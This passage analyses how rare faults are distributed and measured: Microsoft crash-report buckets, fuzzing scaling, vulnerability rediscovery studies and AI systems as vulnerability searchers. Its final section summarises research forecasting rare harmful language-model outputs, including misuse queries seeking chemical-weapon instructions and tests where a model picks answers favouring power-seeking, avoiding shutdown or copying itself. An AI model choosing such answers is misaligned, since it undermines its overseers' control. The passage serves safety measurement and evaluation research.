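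If Microsoft needs more detail, the server requests a small extract of the computer's memory. This includes the *stack*, a list of the functions that were in the middle of running, each called by the one below it. A program with about 500 rules works back through the list to find the function most likely to have caused the crash. It ignores functions that are never the cause, such as those that only copy memory, and rates the core of Windows as a less likely cause than most other code. The result may move the report to a different bucket.

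Developers usually start with the bucket that has the most reports. Some first add up the buckets for each function, since crashes at different points in a function often have the same cause. However, the totals count reports rather than people, and a single computer sent 27,000 reports during a malware outbreak in 2007.

### How unevenly the reports are spread

Before releasing Office 2010, Microsoft gave it to 9,000 of its own staff. Glerum and colleagues ranked each program's buckets from fullest to emptiest and published the share of buckets that held each quarter of the reports. Added up, their figures are:

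| Program | Buckets holding the first 25% of reports | First 50% | First 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 0.23% | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| Outlook | 0.06% | 0.58% | 6.9% |
| PowerPoint | 0.11% | 0.60% | 8.6% |
| Word | 0.06% | 0.33% | 8.3% |

The last quarter of the reports is spread over 88% to 93% of the buckets. In Word, buckets in the first quarter average about 1,600 times as many reports as those in the last.

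Glerum and colleagues call this a Pareto distribution, a power law in which the share of reports in the fullest fraction q of buckets is a fixed power of q. The table doesn't fit one well. For Outlook, a Pareto curve that puts half the reports in the fullest 0.58% of buckets would put a quarter of them in the fullest 0.003%, about a seventeenth of the real figure. A log-normal curve through the same point gives 0.07%, which is close. Three quarters of the reports would be in the fullest 12% of buckets under the Pareto curve and the fullest 3% under the log-normal, and the real figure lies between them. The other three programs show the same pattern.

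The log-normal curves have a σ of 2.1 for Excel and 2.5 to 2.7 for the others, near the bottom of the range that Mullen found for IBM and Stratus products. This agreement is only rough, because the table leaves out faults that nobody had encountered yet, and it counts buckets, which may not correspond to faults.

### What happened after fixes

Three weeks into the Office 2010 trial, developers had already fixed faults behind over 22% of the reports. Glerum and colleagues give two examples from products already in use:

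- A company whose software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, began using the service in May 2007 and dealt with its 20 most reported problems within 30 days. Over five months its share of all kernel crashes fell from 7.6% to 3.8%. If everyone else's crashes stayed level, its own fell by 52%.
- A processor maker already knew of a flaw in one of its chips, but not how often it caused crashes. Two days after it released a correction through Windows Update, reports were down to 20% of their peak.

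Microsoft chose these examples, so they show what a good fix can do rather than what is typical. A comparison of two versions of Windows Vista is less selective. The 500 largest buckets held 65% of the reports for the original version and 58% for its first service pack, a collection of fixes. As developers remove the most frequent faults, the largest remaining buckets account for a smaller share of the reports.

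Crash counts can also become too low for developers to trust. In *Watson*, a 2004 blog post, Microsoft Office manager Chris Pratley writes that his colleagues fixed so many crashes before releasing Office 2003 that they got down to ones with only a handful of reports. They couldn't easily tell whether these reports came from real problems or just from a tester trying to reproduce a known one.

### Where the 80/20 statement comes from

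People often quote Microsoft as having found that about 20% of bugs cause 80% of errors, and that 1% cause half. The earliest known source is an e-mail to customers from its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, dated 2 October 2002. The news site eWeek printed it as *Full Text of 10/02 Ballmer Memo* (2002), and a copy passed on by one recipient, Microsoft's *Connecting with Customers* (2002), has the same wording.

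Ballmer says the figures come from customers' error reports on software by Microsoft and other companies. He doesn't name a product or a period, or say how many reports there were or how bugs were told apart. He also claims, again without counts, that a service pack removed more than half of Office XP's errors. Later writers add no details; Chen, in *Work Harder, Not Smarter*, credits "Microsoft's own analysis", and Microsoft's *windows error reporting and online crash analysis are your friends* only quotes Ballmer.

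Steven Sinofsky, who ran Office development at the time, writes in his memoir Hardcore Software (*061. BSoD to Watson*) that his team noticed a pattern while developing Office XP. The most frequent 20% or so of crashes accounted for more than 80% of the total. The team called this the Watson Curve, after the tool that collected the reports. Pratley remembers a single bug that caused 27% of the crashes in one application. So the statement was probably based on real counts, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have published them.

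The counts were also probably of buckets, because Microsoft's staff used "bug" and "bucket" loosely. For example, the shorter 2011 version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* says that the top 20 *bugs* in the Office 2010 programs caused 30% to 50% of reports, but the graphs it describes show the top 20 *buckets*.

Ballmer's claim is plausible if it refers to buckets. In the Office 2010 table, half the reports came from 0.3% to 1.9% of the buckets, and 80% must have come from somewhere between 7% and 29%. His two figures are also consistent with each other under a Pareto distribution, where 20% of bugs would cause 78% of errors if 1% caused half. Under a log-normal distribution, 20% would cause 93%.

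Both percentages can change as Microsoft collects reports for longer, even if the program and its use stay the same. More rare faults turn up, so the frequent ones become a smaller percentage of all known faults.

### One fault in many buckets, several faults in one

When the reports of one fault are split across several buckets, the data appear to include rare faults that don't exist. Some splitting is almost unavoidable because the first label includes the program's version, so an old fault can start a new bucket with each release. In one sample, 300 million reports produced 25 million buckets, far more than any plausible number of faults.

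For the Office 2010 trial, Glerum and colleagues estimated how many reports were in the wrong bucket because of splitting:

| Program | Total | Alone in a bucket | In an extra bucket for a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 36.8% | 6.2% | 30.6% |
| Word | 28.1% | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| Excel | 21.6% | 4.4% | 17.2% |
| Outlook | 17.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

They present the totals as upper limits. But the figures for extra buckets include only those that developers had examined and recognised, so the true figures could be higher if some splits went unnoticed.

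The figures for buckets with a single report are probably wrong in the other direction. Glerum and colleagues count every such bucket as a mistake, because in their experience real bugs are always reported more than once. That may be true across a billion computers, but 9,000 people using Office for three weeks is only about 520 years of use. With the mix of failure rates that Adams estimated from far fewer reports, 42% of the faults seen in that time would have caused exactly one failure. Even with perfect sorting, those failures would make up 3.7% of all reports, not far below the 4.4% for Excel. Many of the single reports may therefore come from real, rare faults.

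Splitting can also make one very frequent fault look like several fairly frequent ones. Chen describes a programmer who had to halve the crashes and hangs in one component. Five types of failure accounted for over 60% of the reports, and all five turned out to have the same cause, so one fix was enough to meet the target.

Merging has the opposite effect, because several moderately frequent faults can look like one very frequent fault. Windows XP couldn't detect why a program had stopped responding, so every such failure in one version of a program went into one bucket. The 2011 version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* estimates that up to 14% of the kernel crash reports from 2008 were in buckets that wrongly combined different faults. Glerum and colleagues point out that this problem partly corrects itself, since reports keep arriving in the bucket after the first fix and developers then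 look for a second fault.

No simple rule avoids both splitting one fault into several groups and merging different faults. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) shows two crash reports from Eclipse, a tool for programmers, with the same type of error in the same function. Their stacks also share 27 consecutive calls, yet the people who examined the reports traced them to different problems. A rule strict enough to separate these two would split many other faults. *GPTrace* (2025) reports that, on crashes with known causes produced by automated test inputs, one sorting tool split far too much while two others merged too much.

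### Failures that leave no report

The supermarket till that subtracts a discount twice prints the wrong total without crashing, so Windows can't detect the fault. The service does record some failures other than crashes, such as programs that hang or fail to install, and developers can add their own checks. But it never counts a wrong result that no check catches, however often it occurs. A reader's comment under Bott's blog post *Why you should send those error reports to Microsoft* (2005) quotes Pratley agreeing that such faults can annoy people more than crashes do.

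Many crashes go unreported too. Glerum and colleagues estimate that Windows XP users sent 40% to 50% of their error reports and Vista users 70% to 80%. Vista also reported more kinds of failure. The number of reports Microsoft processed grew 30-fold between 2003 and 2009, but this is weak evidence that Windows became less reliable.

The counts also don't show how failures are spread over users. In a 30-day trial of MSN Explorer, a web browser, with 3.6 million users, under 1% had any failure and under 0.18% had two or more. If the true figures were close to these limits, repeated failures were over 30 times as common as they would have been if failures were independent and every user had the same risk. Apparently, some computers were much more prone to failure than others, or one problem caused several crashes in a row. The average failure rate may therefore not describe any individual user,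 as with Adams's rates.

Trial users may also meet different faults from the wider public. *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels* (Mujahid, Costa and Castelluccio, 2024) describes a fault that froze the Firefox web browser. The fault was already in the trial versions, but it affected so few of their users that developers overlooked it. It became obvious only when the general public received the same code.

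### Other collections of crash reports

Al Mamun and colleagues give figures for four open-source projects whose developers had grouped the reports by hand:

| Project | Reports | Groups | Reports per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 55,968 | 47,636 | 1.2 |
| NetBeans | 65,417 | 51,714 | 1.3 |
| Gnome | 218,160 | 100,944 | 2.2 |
| Ubuntu | 15,293 | 3,825 | 4.0 |

In the first three projects, 87% to 91% of the groups contain a single report. This looks like an even longer tail than Microsoft's, but the largest groups account for a much smaller share of the reports. Half of the Eclipse reports come from the largest 41% of the groups, while in the Office programs half come from at most 1.9% of the buckets. Gnome's largest group has 2,067 reports, under 1% of the total. The projects also differ from each other, since only 7.7% of Ubuntu's groups contain a single report.

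The main reason is probably that these reports come from the projects' issue trackers, where people record problems for developers to work on. A crash that happens ten thousand times may lead to only a few entries, because most people don't file one and others find that somebody already has. Frequent faults therefore look much rarer than they are. In *Stack Trace Deduplication*, Shibaev, Sushentsev and colleagues (2024) found about ten times as many reports per group in automatic error reports from the software company JetBrains's products as in the open-source collections. The four projects thus provide little evidence for or against Microsoft's pattern.

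Firefox would make a better comparison because it sends crash reports automatically, as Windows does. *Locating Crashing Faults based on Crash Stack Traces* (2014) linked 49,441 Firefox reports to 103 faults, an average of 480 reports per fault. The average doesn't show how unevenly the reports were spread across faults, and the paper included only faults that developers had fixed, which probably left out most of the rare ones. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its recent crash reports but groups them by a signature similar to Microsoft's labels, and one fault can have several signatures. No recent counts per fault appear to be available for Firefox or the Linux kernel.

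## Fuzzing and security vulnerabilities: when someone searches for the rare faults

Crash reports depend on users running into a fault by accident. Testers can search for faults deliberately by *fuzzing*, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines as repeatedly running a program with generated inputs that may be malformed. Fuzzing tools can often try over 1,000 inputs a second. They usually check for crashes and memory errors, which they can detect without a correct output to compare against.

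Fuzzing replaces the ordinary usage profile with a very different one, which changes the rate of each fault. Suppose a photo viewer crashes on any file with a picture width of zero. No camera writes such a file, so the fault's rate in ordinary use is practically zero. If one in ten million of the fuzzer's inputs has a zero width, a fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second will hit the fault about every three hours. The supermarket till's fault does occur in ordinary use, but a fuzzer would hardly ever trigger it, because random bytes would hardly ever form a valid sale with the three required features. Even if they did, the fuzzer wouldn't notice the wrong total.

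The rates at which faults appear can also change during a run. A *blackbox* fuzzer gets no information about what happens inside the program, so each fault keeps the same chance of appearing. A *greybox* fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further inputs by altering it. Once it has an input that gets close to a fault, that fault becomes much easier to trigger.

### What more machines buy

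Google has fuzzed its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines since 2016. By 2020 this had turned up about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how many more faults a tester could find with more machines. They ran two widely used greybox fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, for over four years of processor time in total:

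| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, each with a known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one program, libxml2) | 10 |

They concluded that twice as many machines can find the same faults in half the time, but that finding more faults in the same time takes many more machines, because each doubling finds only about as many additional faults as the one before. Across the 25 programs in the test suite, a doubling found roughly one more vulnerability. At that rate, finding ten more would take 1,024 times as many machines.

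However, Böhme and Falk only simulated the thousands of machines, dividing the time stamps of their existing runs by the number of machines. An event after 340 minutes on one machine thus counts as an event after 40 seconds on 512. The first conclusion therefore follows from the method of calculation. The second is a real measurement, but of how discoveries slow down as a fuzzer runs longer. Similarly, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), the amount of code reached in a seven-day experiment grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

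Real machines would do worse than simulated ones because they have to share what they find. In a preliminary experiment, 32 greybox fuzzers that didn't share their inputs scaled little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers.

### Why known faults are cheap and new ones expensive

A fault that appears once in a million inputs has a 10% chance of turning up within 100,000 inputs, a 63% chance within a million and a chance of over 99.99% within ten million. Ten machines sharing the inputs find this fault in a tenth of the time.

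New faults become harder to find because the remaining ones are rarer. Doubling the number of inputs mainly reveals faults about half as frequent as those found just before, so the number of new faults in each doubling gives a rough count of the faults in successive bands of the rate distribution. A constant number of new faults per doubling would mean that faults are spread about evenly across these bands.

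That is the geometric sequence from the earlier comparison of shapes. Böhme and Falk call it a power law, but they spread the logarithms of the rates evenly in their simulation. Under a power law like the one that fits the frequent end of Adams's table, each doubling would reveal about 1.6 times as many new faults as the previous one.

Their main evidence for a constant number per doubling is that a straight line fits the results with an R² of typically 97% to 99% (100% would be a perfect fit). For most of the programs the line covers only three doublings, and over that range a straight line would also fit a power law like Adams's with an R² of about 97%. One test, with the 25 known vulnerabilities, covers eight doublings. Over eight doublings a power law would give an R² of only about 83%, but the test gave 98.6%.

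We can infer little about the faults within one program even from this result, because LibFuzzer stops at the first crash and each run could reveal at most one fault. The line shows how the difficulty of finding a first crash varies from program to program. The amount of code reached does describe individual programs, but it was less regular. In three of the six programs tested with AFL, adding machines increased the code reached by even less than the straight line predicts. In libxml2, progress suddenly sped up and then settled on a new line.

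To illustrate the consequences for security, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their estimate, an attacker with five million machines would then have a chance of about 15% or less of finding another critical bug in a month.

Their own rule implies a much higher chance than 15%. The attacker's month would roughly triple the number of inputs tried so far. If a hundredfold increase reveals five bugs, a threefold increase reveals 5 × log 3 ÷ log 100, or 1.2 bugs on average, which makes the chance of finding at least one about 70%. The 15% is probably log 2 ÷ log 100, which is the share of the five bugs that one doubling would reveal, not the probability of finding a bug.

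### Estimating what the next input will reveal

A tester deciding whether to continue needs to know how likely the next input is to reveal something new. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) takes a method for this from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input reveals something new is

**number of things seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs so far**

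The things can be faults, paths through the code or anything else that a tester can count.

The estimate works because faults seen once and faults not yet seen have similar rates. The expected number of faults seen exactly once in n inputs is the sum of n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) over all faults. Dividing by n leaves the sum of p·(1 − p)^(n−1). If one input rarely triggers several faults, the chance that the next input triggers an unseen fault is almost the same sum, with n in place of n − 1. For small p, this second sum is also Miller's formula for the failure rate that would remain if developers had fixed every fault seen so far. The tester doesn't need to know the distribution of rates or the total number of faults.

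Suppose the program with three classes of fault from the first section handles a million sales in 100 months and nobody fixes anything. On average, about 20 faults will appear. The ten frequent ones cause about ten failures each, while about nine middling faults and one rare one cause a single failure each. Ten faults seen once in a million sales give an estimate of one new fault per 100,000 sales, or 0.10 a month, which matches the failure rate in the earlier table.

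The method requires finding the same faults repeatedly, which happens often in fuzzing. A 2023 post on Shape of Code describes eight fuzzers that found 77 distinct faults in a program called JasPer and repeatedly hit the same ones. Without these repeats, nobody could tell which faults were seen only once. The post treats the repeats as a waste of processor time, since researchers used to fix each fault before continuing.

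In one example from *STADS*, the estimated chance of finding a new path fell to about a ninth, from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24. Under Böhme and Falk's rule, each doubling of inputs reveals the same number of new paths, so twice as many inputs should have halved the chance. This fuzzer was running out of new paths faster than the rule would predict.

When a fuzzer has found no faults, the count of faults seen once is zero, and so is the estimate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the chance of finding any new path or other new behaviour as an upper limit on the chance of finding a fault. This is reasonable if a failure always shows up as new behaviour, but the limit can be too low if a fault lies on a path the fuzzer has already taken many times and is triggered only by one particular number it hasn't tried.

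The estimate can mislead in other ways too:

- *Few things seen once.* If there are only three, the 95% range for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low.
- *Changing inputs.* The formula assumes that the next input comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A greybox fuzzer can break into a new part of the program just after the estimate has fallen, as may have happened with libxml2.
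- *Bad sorting.* If software puts one failure of a known fault into its own group, as Microsoft's crash sorting sometimes did, the count of faults seen once goes up.

Above all, the estimate applies to the fuzzer's own inputs, and an attacker may choose very different ones.

### An attacker needs only one

A *vulnerability* is a fault or feature that lets someone manipulate a computer in ways its owner didn't intend. The danger depends on how long the vulnerability takes to find, and has little to do with how often ordinary use triggers it. Once an attacker knows which input triggers it, a mean time to failure of 5,000 years offers no protection, because the attacker can send that input as often as necessary.

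*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) argued that a large number of rare faults favours attackers. In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker should find one in about that time. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker found. Fixing those 1,000 bugs increases the attacker's expected search from 1,000 hours to only 1,001.

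Anderson calls this an extreme case, and it is so extreme because every fault has the same rate. When rates differ, defenders remove the easy faults first and leave the attacker with harder ones. By the 130th failure of the command and control system described earlier, total test time was about 70 times the expected wait for the next failure. An attacker using the same kind of test would need about a 70th of the testers' effort to find something they had missed, compared with a thousandth in Anderson's example. If only one fault in 20 were a vulnerability, the attacker would need more than a quarter of the testers' effort. The attacker still has an advantage, but its size depends on how the rates are distributed and how many of the faults an attacker can use.

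Most of Anderson's paper is about whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. He assumes, as in the worst-case bound, that the failure rate is inversely proportional to testing time. If keeping the source closed makes every bug seven times harder to find, attackers need seven times as long to find each one, but testers have also removed fewer bugs. The two effects cancel, so in the ideal case open and closed programs are equally secure. In practice, he notes, attackers can concentrate on one neglected component, while defenders have to protect everything.

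### How often two people find the same vulnerability

Governments sometimes keep a vulnerability secret so they can use it for espionage or police work. The risk to the public depends partly on whether someone else will find it. Two studies from 2017 measured this and got quite different answers.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often developers received reports of the same serious vulnerability from more than one party. They found a second report for 12.7% of 2,679 vulnerabilities:

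| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported again | Share | Of those, found three or more times | Expected if all were equally easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% | about 20% | 6% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% | about 30% | 7% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% | about 30% | 12% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% | not given | not calculated |

The last column is calculated from the shares, assuming that every vulnerability in a product receives further reports at the same average rate. Repeated finds were two and a half to four times as common as this calculation predicts, and one vulnerability had 11 duplicate reports. This suggests that some vulnerabilities are much easier to find than others. Part of the excess could also arise because some fixes take longer, which leaves more time for duplicate reports, and because researchers may look where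 others have just had success.

The first version of the paper gave higher rates; The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported 15% to 20%. Herr and colleagues then found that Chrome's records labelled some reports as duplicates when the same person, or Google's own fuzzer, had found the same bug twice. They checked these reports by hand and removed them. The corrected rates may be too low, because people have little reason to report a vulnerability once a fix is public. For example, OpenSSL's records list only one discoverer of the Heartbleed vulnerability, although two groups found it within days of each other.

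In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a private collection of more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities after a year. CyberScoop gives the study's other figures as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Herr and colleagues had found higher rates at three months, 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

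Ablon and Bogart's yearly figure of 5.7% should be read with caution, because they also estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its vulnerability becomes known. If the chance of discovery were constant, that average would imply that 13.5% of vulnerabilities become known in the first year, more than twice their figure.

Much of the gap between the studies comes from which vulnerabilities they include. Herr and colleagues studied vulnerabilities that had already been reported to the developers, so ones that are easy to find are likely to be over-represented. They counted rediscovery by anyone, including the developer's own staff. Ablon and Bogart started from vulnerabilities that a skilled private group had found and turned into exploits, and counted one as rediscovered only if it later became publicly known. These vulnerabilities were probably harder to find, and most were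 in closed-source products. Herr and colleagues accept that the two studies address different questions, but they doubt that the true rediscovery rate can be as low as 1% after 90 days.

The RAND collection is the closer match for secret government vulnerabilities, but it is small, outsiders can't check it, and only about 127 of its vulnerabilities had dates accurate enough for some of the analysis. Neither study can include people who find a vulnerability and keep it secret, so both miss some of the rediscoveries that matter most.

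### What a low overlap means

In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, the two teams' joint presentation at Black Hat in 2017, Ablon offered two explanations for low rediscovery rates. There may be so many vulnerabilities that two searchers seldom find the same one, or each may be hard to find. If there are many, disclosing and fixing one gives little protection, because an attacker can use another.

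If all faults were equally easy to find, you could estimate their total number from the overlap between two testers' findings. If each tester finds 100 faults and ten are the same, each has found about a tenth of the total, so there must be about 1,000. This estimate can be far too low when some faults occur much more often than others. If two testers each use the three-class program for 100 months, each finds about 20 faults, and about 11 are the same, nearly all from the frequent class. The calculation then gives 39 faults, although the program has 1,110.

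Rediscovery also becomes less common as developers fix the frequent faults. In the same example, another tester has a 53% chance of finding any given fault the first tester found. If developers had already removed the ten frequent faults, that chance would be 9%. Herr and colleagues cite a simulation by the bug-reporting company HackerOne and academic researchers in which the rediscovery rate was also lower for hardened software (under 1%) than for immature software (9%).

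In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter traced vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD back to the version that introduced them. Of those reported over seven and a half years, 62% were already in the code when that period began. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over time, but half of them took at least 2.6 years to be found.

This is some evidence that finding and fixing vulnerabilities uses up the supply, contrary to the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that it has little long-term value. The evidence is indirect, because reports would also fall if people searched old code less. A falling rate also doesn't show that few vulnerabilities remain. Rediscovery studies measure how often two searchers find the same fault, whereas the OpenBSD data show how quickly all the searchers together exhaust the faults they can find. Both rates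 could be low in a program with a long tail of rare faults.

### AI systems as a new kind of searcher

Language models that read code and try out inputs can also look for vulnerabilities. When a model finds a fault that people and fuzzers have missed for 20 years, it may just have searched more than they did, or the faults that are easy for it to find may be different from the ones that are easy for them.

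The age of a vulnerability doesn't show whether a better method or more effort uncovered it. Old programs contain much old code, so their rare faults are often old, whoever finds them. If each doubling of effort reveals one more fault, a tenfold increase reveals about three that everyone had missed, even if the method hasn't changed.

But how hard a fault is to find depends on the method. Security researcher Cornelius Aschermann responded to Böhme and Falk that better ways of altering inputs can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. Suppose a program crashes only when an input contains one particular sequence of eight bytes. A fuzzer that guesses blindly at 1,000 inputs a second would need nearly 600 million years on average. Anyone who reads the code, human or machine, may see the sequence written there, but might overlook a memory error that a fuzzer hits within minutes.

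A list of successes doesn't show whether a searcher searched more or searched differently, because it omits the faults the searcher missed and the number of attempts it made. A fairer test would be to put known faults back into a program, as the Boeing team did, and have fuzzers and AI systems search it many times. If both find the faults in much the same order, the AI system is only faster or slower. If the order differs, the two methods find the faults at different relative rates.

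The answer affects how much protection earlier testing provides. If an AI system finds faults in the same order as a fuzzer, years of fuzzing will have removed most of the faults the AI system could find quickly. If the order is different, the AI system may often find faults that the fuzzer rarely finds, and the first attacker or defender to use it will be searching a program that nobody has tested in this way. In both cases, the search does not change how often ordinary users encounter the faults.

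## Rare responses of language models, measured query by query

A fuzzer has to try new inputs to find new failures, but testers of a language model can also find them by sending the same input again, because the reply is partly random. The model builds a reply out of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get 9,999 harmless replies and one harmful one.

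In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that a test is too small to show. They use each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a single reply to it shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a chemical weapon. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 will look safe in almost any ordinary test, but if people send it a million times, about ten replies will show the behaviour.

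### Measuring a behaviour that hasn't occurred

Counting failures in a large sample of replies is the obvious way to estimate an elicitation probability, but it may not distinguish a very small probability from zero. If the probability is 1 in 100 million, 10,000 replies will almost certainly contain no failure.

Jones and colleagues get round this by choosing a harmful reply in advance. The model's own calculations give the probability of each token after the ones before it, and the probability of the whole reply is the product:

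**P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …**

If a reply has eight tokens, each with a probability of 10%, its probability is 1 in 100 million. This can be calculated in one pass through the model, without generating the reply. But the figure covers only that exact wording, so the chance that the model says the same thing in some form is higher.

They used two other measures. One is the probability of a crucial keyword, such as the name of an ingredient, once the reply has reached the point where the keyword belongs. This gives higher values, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. The other is the share of sampled replies that contain the keyword anywhere, which is closest to what a developer wants to know but again requires many samples.

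### A line through the ten highest scores

The forecast concerns the riskiest queries, since they are the most likely to produce the behaviour. It takes four steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in deployment, and calculate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 1 in 100 million has a score of −2.9, 1 in a million has −2.6, and 50% has 0.37. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so extending the scores upwards can never give a probability above 1.
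3. Take the ten highest scores. About 1 query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, and about 1 in 100 as high as the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, and extend it to rarer queries:

**ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ c − a·ψ**

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows, and one of these, the Gumbel pattern, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the way language models improve during training. They tested whether it worked but did not prove that elicitation probabilities must follow it.

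For an invented example, suppose the line puts the riskiest 1 query in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at 10⁻⁶ or more. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and a straight line means that it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold step:

| Riskiest one query in | Elicitation probability at least | Failures per billion queries, from here to the next row |
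|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 9.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 8.5 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | 4.7 |
| 10 million | 1 in 79 | 1.7 |
| 100 million | 1 in 27 | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 | 0.1 |

A billion queries would produce about 30 failures, over 96% of them from the riskiest 0.1% of queries. Most of the failures would come from queries with a rarity between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which are not the very riskiest. A test set of 1,000 would probably contain none of these queries.

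The forecast depends heavily on the ten scores. If the line had put the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at three times the probability, the forecast for the riskiest 1 in a million would be 1 in 66 instead of 1 in 340.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested the method on misuse using ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each one, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They then split the queries at random into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, to compare each forecast with the actual highest probability in the deployment set.

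In a second experiment, on misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. It answered them under about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose the misaligned answer.

As a baseline, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set. They call this the log-normal method, but it assumes that the logarithm of −ln p is normally distributed, whereas Mullen's model of fault rates assumes that the logarithm of the rate is. The baseline's errors are therefore not evidence against log-normal fault rates.

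The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful reply | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries whose keyword probability passes a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful reply in the whole deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest share of sampled replies with the keyword | 0.17 | not available |
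| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make the misaligned answer the likelier one | 1.05 | 4.1 |

In the first row, the average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Forecasts from the longer test sets were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

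Many of the worst misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. An error of 0.02 may be acceptable if a failure is a minor annoyance, but it is large if even one failure would be a disaster. At least the forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The very small errors further down come from easier tasks. In the sampling experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the highest value in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. Using the line instead reduced the error to a factor of 1.5. When no query in the test set reached 50% but one in the deployment set did, the forecast predicted this three times out of four.

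Jones and colleagues list several limits. Because the forecast uses only ten points, it is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and the set may be too small to show the true tail. They did not study what happens if deployment queries come from a different source than the test queries, for example because attackers adapt. The multiple-choice questions were few and artificial, and a model may act differently when it can answer freely.

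No deployment in the experiments was more than about a thousand times larger than its test set. The researchers say that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is twice as far on that plot as anything they checked.

### Queries of a kind that the test set lacks

In a later test, described in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts from real people that were marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, using eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was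 too low by a factor of about 60, although there were only eight times as many deployment prompts as test prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts:

- *Chance.* The top ten scores vary from one test set to the next. With the usual way of assigning shares to them, the fitted line is too steep on average and the forecast too high. This may be why only 34% of the misuse forecasts were too low.
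- *Curvature.* If the true relationship bends, a straight line can be too high or too low.
- *Missing kinds of query.* If deployment includes a rare and risky kind of query that the test set happens to lack, the forecast is too low.

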